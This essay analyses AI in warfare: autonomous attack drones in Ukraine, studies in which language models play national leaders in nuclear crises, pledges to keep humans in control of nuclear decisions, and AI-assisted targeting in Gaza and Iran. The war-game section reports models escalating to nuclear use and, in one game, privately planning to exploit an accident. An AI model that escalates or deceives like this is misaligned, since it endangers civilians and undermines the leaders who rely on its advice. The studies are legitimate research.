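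One answer to jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it as it flies. The video and commands travel through the cable instead of by radio. Russian forces began to gain an advantage from these drones in mid-2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), and Ukraine then raced to catch up. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades, so the technology was simple enough to produce in large numbers. But the cable is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive and its flight is shorter.

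The pilot of a cable drone decides everything that the pilot of a radio drone decides, right up to impact.

### Software that follows the pilot's target

The other answer to jamming is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it again in each new picture and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack without the pilot.

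Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the tracking software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. The basic version follows a moving shape that stands out from the background but cannot tell a tank from a tractor, so the pilot's judgement is the only check on what it is following.

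The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack later. If a bus pulls up beside the marked truck after the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off. This removes a safeguard that piloted drones had but many older weapons, such as artillery shells, never did.

The software can also lose its target. In footage from January 2024, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War saw a Lancet-3, a more expensive Russian attack drone, lock onto an armoured vehicle that a person had chosen, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris instead.

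### How well terminal guidance works

Bondar's 2025 study estimated the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. She drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, so the figure is an informed estimate rather than the result of a controlled trial. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reported that such software can fly a drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres and that operators need only 30 minutes of training.

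A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years was less impressed, telling journalists in May 2025 that it was still "raw". According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. Bondar's sources reported recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat. Different cameras and aircraft may explain some of the gap, since the manufacturer said guidance worked better on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

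An army has good reason to buy the module even if the highest estimates are wrong. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so the army spends about $3,300 on drones for each hit. If a $100 module raised the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit would cost $800. The module would save money at any hit rate above 18 per cent.

In 2024, the Ukrainian armed forces bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while the country produced about two million drones in total. Russia appears to have moved faster with its Molniya drone. Bondar writes that all versions now in mass production have basic AI functions. The Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, but only 400 Lancets.

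### When the software chooses the target

A drone becomes an autonomous weapon when its software selects the target and nobody has to approve the choice. Terminal guidance alone does not make it one, because a person has already selected the target.

| Type of drone | What a person decides | Can a person stop the attack near the end? | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | The target and the whole approach | Yes, unless the enemy jams the link | No |
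| Piloted by cable | The target and the whole approach | Yes, unless the cable breaks | No |
| Terminal guidance | The target | Only while the link works | No |
| Onboard target selection | The area and the kinds of target | Not if the drone has no receiver | Yes |

The Russian V2U seems to have crossed this line in 2025. Drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July still had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have supervised them. Those intercepted in October and November had a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no communication equipment, so Ukraine had nothing to jam. Bondar concludes that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous. The qualification is needed because nobody outside Russia has watched the software make a decision in flight.

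Ukraine's Hornet drone is harder to classify. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. If no person approves each strike, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. Brown's description doesn't establish whether anyone does, and public information about individual attacks often leaves the human role unclear (Anews, November 2026).

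### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, summarised the findings.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to find its way and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. They believe operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose what to hit there, probably a propane tank.

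The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tank, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the silent radios, missing antennas and readable code support the same conclusion.

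The case is weaker evidence that AI removes responsibility. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and they can be held responsible for that choice whatever the software did afterwards. The immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to fly over a building, which could equally have happened to a drone with fixed coordinates. A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the operators had sent the drone to search a whole district and it had mistaken a bus for a military truck.

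Jamming cannot stop a drone that has no radio, so Zaporizhzhia's defenders have begun trying to disrupt its visual guidance. They have put up about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to keep the software from recognising them. This may save the tanks, but a drone that misses them still carries its explosives and may hit something else.

### Ukraine's rule and its own tests

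Ukrainian producers and officers generally say that a person still makes the strike decision. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment, for example, said his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and attack targets on their own, according to a New Scientist report that the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom relayed in June 2026.

But in the same report, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the company Aero Center, claimed that Ukraine had carried out an autonomous attack. He said that two years earlier ten quadcopters had searched part of the front near Bakhmut, programmed to destroy whatever their software recognised. According to him, the operators had no video and could not intervene, and piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. There is no footage of the attack, and a company founder has an obvious reason to advertise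 what drones can do.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, gave the claim some support. According to Tom's Hardware, he told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The killings he described may have happened in the Bakhmut attack rather than a second one, but his account makes a blanket denial hard to believe.

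According to Kokhanovskyi, the Defence Ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack has prevented wider use, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it.

In November 2026 an Associated Press report carried by WFTV cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in "some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out. That fits the named cases, but Russia may be moving beyond isolated tests. In December, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* cited Rob Lee, an American military analyst, who said that Russia was increasingly using AI-equipped drones against Ukrainian cities and planned to put AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027. He also said that automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

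Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. Some Russian designs can select targets, while others can only navigate without satellites. It is not clear which kind hit the city. The onboard computer can cost as little as $100, so price will not keep such weapons rare for long.

### Did anyone decide to remove the human?

Each step solved a practical problem. Terminal guidance let a drone finish an attack after the link failed, and removing the modem from the V2U left the enemy with no link to jam. An engineer could make both changes without any view on whether machines should decide whom to kill. To that extent, the case supports the pope's fear that competition erodes human control.

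However, a broken link does not by itself turn terminal guidance into target selection. Somebody had to train the Molniya's software to recognise propane tanks, put them on its target list and launch the drone with permission to attack them. Investigators could reconstruct some of these decisions from the wreckage.

Ukrainians have also argued over autonomy as a policy, and some officials openly favour it. As minister, Fedorov told The New York Times, in an interview relayed by the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg, that autonomous weapons were the new nuclear weapons and would protect the countries that had them. He met resistance from Ukrainian commanders who thought his plans for robotic warfare had little to do with life in the trenches.

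Cable-guided drones are the clearest evidence that jamming does not inevitably remove human control. Both armies adopted them in large numbers in response to the same jamming, and a pilot controls each drone until impact. The armies chose cable because it worked sooner than machine vision, and no ethical rule was needed. But a drone cannot trail a cable for 100 miles, and cable does not ease a shortage of skilled pilots. Human control therefore seems more likely to last near the front than in long-range attacks. Satellite links can keep a pilot involved at longer distances, and Russia has reportedly used Starlink on a reconnaissance version of the Molniya, but these links rely on radio, which can be jammed.

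Armies also have selfish reasons to keep an operator. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. As the software improves, armies will be less restrained by the fear of hitting their own side, and a rule that protects enemy civilians will matter more.

### Why this war cannot show whether such weapons start wars

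Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, before either army had used the systems described here, so they cannot have caused it. The war is evidence of how fighting changes weapons, but not of whether weapons make a government more willing to fight.

The pressure towards autonomy also depends on the fighting. Jammers operate every day, pilots are scarce, and the Hornet's developers could train it on thousands of hours of wartime footage of Russian equipment. A country at peace has none of these reasons to give up human control, though it may copy the finished weapon.

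The war in Ukraine also provides little evidence about accidental escalation, because the two sides already attack each other daily. A drone that hits the wrong building in Zaporizhzhia adds to an existing conflict. The same mistake on a quiet border might be the first shot of a war, and leaders would have to decide within hours whether it was deliberate. Evidence about that danger has to come from crises between countries that are not yet at war, or from experiments that simulate them.

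## War games with language models, and the risk of unintended escalation

A crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted if leaders act on a false alarm, or if two armed forces respond to each other's moves too fast for anyone to stop them. No known war has begun this way because of AI, so the evidence comes from older accidents and from experiments in which language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders.

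### How machines could push a crisis into war

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the new system. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning anyway, but he gave them no reason to consider firing.

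His scepticism also made statistical sense, because nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a good warning system will be false. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that the system never misses a real attack.

| Chance of an attack on a given day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
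| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

In calm times, 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false even if AI made false alarms ten times rarer. During a crisis, the same alarm is much harder to dismiss. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Greater reliability also carries a risk, because a crew that has not seen a false alarm for years may stop looking for reasons to doubt the next alarm.

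AI could give leaders more or less time to think. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Software that sorts radar and satellite data quickly would leave more of those minutes for deliberation. But a government that expects its enemy to decide in seconds may act sooner instead.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the usual analogy for two automated systems reacting to each other. In an already nervous market, a large investor used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, while other buyers withdrew. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent, but it regained much of that within half an hour. Futures prices stopped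 falling after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

Weapons could get into a similar loop. If each side answers with 20 per cent more force than it has just received, the force grows about sixfold after ten responses. Between governments this might take weeks, and a diplomat could interrupt it. Between a drone swarm and an automated air-defence battery it might take seconds, and no authority above the two armies can pause the fighting as a stock exchange can pause trading. Unlike trades, though, weapons take time to fly and soon run out, so a loop between machines might end in a small clash unless people chose to continue it.

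The people making that choice may not know whether the other side ordered the attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India publicly admitted this two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, but months afterwards it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. With an autonomous weapon, even the country that launched it might need days to find out whether the software malfunctioned or followed its instructions in a way nobody foresaw.

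### The first experiments, in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which language models ran eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

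They scored each action by severity, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. None of the models calmed the situation to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26, and the model took about one nuclear action per game. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes commercial models safer and more obedient took about 20 per game.

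The games also produced something like an arms race. Military capacity rose under every model in every scenario, although countries could choose to disarm and doing so improved their political stability. Some of this rivalry came from the instructions, which described certain countries as wanting to overturn the world order. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and acknowledged that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

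Their study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to people and to models. The researchers recruited 214 experts, many with military, intelligence or government experience, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first round, the team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the team had to plan a response. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same game, 80 times per set-up.

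The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets, and GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to open fire on the Chinese vessels.

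GPT-3.5 also reacted strangely to the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers included them in the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on the vessels more often. It may have given more weight to the first priority than to the third.

The models also did not imitate individual people well. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated advisers hardly ever argued. This lack of argument would be a serious fault in a planning tool, since one reason to have several advisers is that somebody may object.

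The researchers told some human teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no effect on what the teams recommended. This is also worrying, because it suggests that experienced people in charge of a weapon may not adjust to its known faults.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

All of those models are now old. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested three newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. He had them play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in total.

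On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne calls such a list an escalation ladder, after the American strategist Herman Kahn.

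In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than on cities. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest choice any model made, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

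GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost every one. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent. Payne points out that a safety test without time pressure could therefore miss dangerous behaviour. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, and he admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

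Payne also added accidents to the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. The models could have explained the mistake publicly, but they sometimes planned to exploit it instead. In one game, Gemini proposed in its private reasoning to use an accident because the accident made its country look more reckless than it was.

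Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme moves, a final warning in one game and tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's cities. In a few footnotes, Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, which contradicts his own results.

### How far to trust the results

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought extra gains. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw how the territory changed, so they could learn that restraint led to losing territory.

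The prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. One scenario stated that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, but added that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national destruction. All three cases of all-out war occurred in these two scenarios.

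The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, but two of the actions above it on the ladder are threats. A game in which a model threatened to destroy cities but fired nothing would still count.

Even so, the set-up cannot explain all the results. In a scenario where a country would supposedly lose its allies if it backed down, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Other pairings in the same scenario escalated quickly. The models therefore differ, but 21 games are too few to measure the differences precisely.

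In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger study with less alarming results, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

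GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 64 per cent of its games. Some of the gap between the studies arises because a game contains many decisions. A 2 per cent chance per decision becomes about a 26 per cent chance over 15 independent decisions. The rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent, a deadline and a score that rewards bolder moves. A real crisis has an opponent and often a deadline, but no rule that the more violent side gains ground.

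The benchmark also showed that the models' advice can be unreliable. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

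The wording and even the language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see this sensitivity as good news. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider de-escalation reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear actions to zero. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security, especially as the US government is already adopting them.

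The evidence comes from one model and ten runs per condition, and some escalation remained under every prompt. If 50 words in a prompt can make a model much less aggressive, different wording could make it more aggressive, and an anxious official in a crisis might write such a prompt without intending that effect.

None of the newer studies compares models directly with people in the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares the models' choices with records of how governments behaved in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. This comparison is useful for ordinary threats and troop movements, but the record cannot show how a human leader would behave in the situations Payne invented, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945 and none has ever used one against a nuclear-armed enemy.

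Neither language models nor human players have anything to lose in a simulation, but human players at least know what a burned city would mean for people they love. Multiple-choice questions add another distortion by restricting the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine diplomacy with pressure.

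There is no public evidence that any state has let a language model decide whether to use force in an international crisis. The more realistic danger is that a model writes the summary a leader reads or the list of options the leader chooses from. The war-game experiments give good reason not to rely on a single answer from such a tool. They cannot show how likely the tool is to cause a war, because none measured what a human leader would do with its advice.

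### When drones and better information calm a crisis

Using machines in place of people can also limit escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals respond to versions of a crisis that differed only in whether enemy fire had brought down a crewed aircraft or a drone. The groups that lost a drone responded with less force. No pilot had died, so they felt less need for revenge.

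Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then cancelled them. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, and he may have had other reasons, but his explanation matches what Lin-Greenberg's players did.

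In the same experiments, however, players were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft on a dangerous mission. Drones may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less likely to escalate. The overall risk of war depends on the size of both effects. For example, if drones doubled the number of clashes but made each one only a third as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would fall by a third.

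This evidence concerns piloted drones that people shot down. It is much weaker for autonomous weapons that kill someone by mistake, as in Lamparth's second round, because the victim's government has deaths to avenge. In such cases, agreements on how to handle incidents could help by giving the other side a quick and believable way to say that it did not order the attack.

Better information can also prevent panic. AI that compares satellite, radar and other data might have recognised the sunlight that set off a false Soviet missile warning in 1983. A government that can see its neighbour's troops returning to barracks has less reason to strike first. The benefit is greatest when the extra evidence comes from independent sensors. If one model combines everything into a single warning, an officer may be unable to see that the radar and satellite data conflict.

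### Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands

For nuclear weapons, governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that a person will decide whether to use them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements.

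A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) went further and called for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, which includes both the final decision and the networks that carry warnings and orders. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies that rule out any AI system starting a nuclear attack on its own.

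The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists this final vote next to the draft's committee number, so readers can easily mistake it for the committee's vote.

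The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China did not vote for it either. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the text or abstained, and linked this to old disputes over regulating how they use nuclear weapons.

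Britain and France opposed the resolution although they already accept its principle. They have promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", but the word "critical" leaves them free to decide which actions count. The resolution covers the entire system and includes a request that they publish how they apply the rule, which could reveal details they would rather keep from an enemy. It also begins with the statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear states commonly resist such language.

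The opponents seem to have had different motives. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against a general resolution on military AI, which passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. Britain and France did not vote against that resolution, so their objection seems to be specifically to this text on nuclear command.

Neither the Lima statement nor the resolution defines human control precisely enough to settle a difficult case. Suppose an AI system replaced Petrov and told the Soviet leader that an attack was under way. The leader would still make the decision, so the Lima promise would be kept, even though no one with Petrov's knowledge had been there to question the alarm. The resolution's demand for human oversight of the whole system comes closer to covering this case, but it does not specify how much a person must understand or how much time they must have.

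Neither text lets one state check another's behaviour. The Lima statement does not require states to report anything. The resolution invites states to describe their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

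Checking whether humans make the final decision would be difficult even with more goodwill. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible if a first strike killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers have said that a small crew in a bunker had to make the final decision, but outside experts have had to rely largely on such accounts.

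## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: what human approval amounts to

Armies have used decision-support software to help choose targets in Gaza since 2023 and in Iran since February 2026. The Israeli and American militaries have both answered critics by saying that people make the decisions. How much control those people have depends largely on how much time they get and what they can check.

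### From surveillance data to a target list

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024 Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer can order the attack from the same screen.

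Many targets come from intelligence databases rather than starting as a yellow box. An analyst may have listed a building years earlier, in which case the software starts from an old human judgement that may no longer be true.

People can step in at several points. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times (2026), reports that American practice has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. But The Decoder reported that target vetting, the step that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional. A commander can therefore approve a strike in good faith when nobody has recently checked what the building is.

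### Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets, according to the text that Progressive Hub reposted. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

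Lavender identified people instead of objects. It learned the characteristics of known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Abraham took examples of these characteristics from *The Human-Machine Team*, a book that the head of an Israeli intelligence unit had published under a pseudonym. The book describes a similar machine, and its examples include changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At one point the list of people with high scores had as many as 37,000 names. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the program would have learned to give high scores to people like them.

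Two other systems worked alongside Lavender. According to The Conversation, Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposed buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to a family.

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, the army checked a few hundred of Lavender's names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch women listed by mistake, since the militants being sought were men, but it could not detect that a man had been misidentified because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

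If 10 per cent of 37,000 entries were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. Reviewers who caught half would leave 1,850. To leave only 370, they would have to catch nine in ten, which seems far beyond what a 20-second check could do.

None of these figures is a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and often killed other people when it bombed targets at home. Abraham's sources said officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The error rate is uncertain, since it comes from a single early sample. The size of the list changed as officers raised or lowered the score at which someone counted as suspicious, and a lower threshold would probably have led to more mistakes.

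The length of the list alone does not explain why the reviews were so short. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, 100 officers could have finished in about 23 working days. An army that had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists could probably have found 100 officers, but it would have had to bomb more slowly.

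### The Israeli denial and later inquiries

The Israeli military said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, the statement did not deny that Lavender existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarised the military's position: the output was only advisory, and people made the key decisions. The two sides disagree mostly about practice, since officers under pressure can approve names in seconds even when the rules require an independent examination.

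Later investigators confirmed parts of this account. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, the Gospel and a system for tracking phones. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) repeats the group's finding that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raises the risk to civilians. The finding does not trace particular deaths to the tools. Human Rights Watch still relies on +972's reporting for the 20-second figure.

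In December 2024 The New York Times reported, after interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said that its forces had kept to the law. Lavender could supply names faster than analysts could, but senior officers set the limit on how many civilians a strike could put at risk.

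### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that Maven had helped find and rank about that many. Maven then included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cited the Post for a more modest claim, that the software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Neither account shows how many targets the software found by itself and how many were already in American files.

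Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, RTÉ reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well Maven had performed.

A day has 86,400 seconds. If all the reviewing had taken place on the day of the strikes, with each team checking one target at a time and never resting, the available time would have been:

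| Targets a day | Time for each with one review team | Time for each with ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the first day) | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 342 (the average over 38 days) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |

The second row uses a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The real review times are secret. Planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, so an officer may have spent much longer than 86 seconds on some of them. The table is more useful for estimating staffing needs. If a careful check takes an hour, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours of work, and an army must either find the people to do it or strike fewer targets.

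### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which American records listed as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children.

The site had once been part of the military compound next door. Builders had walled it off by about 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies people in front of the building in an image from December 2025. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

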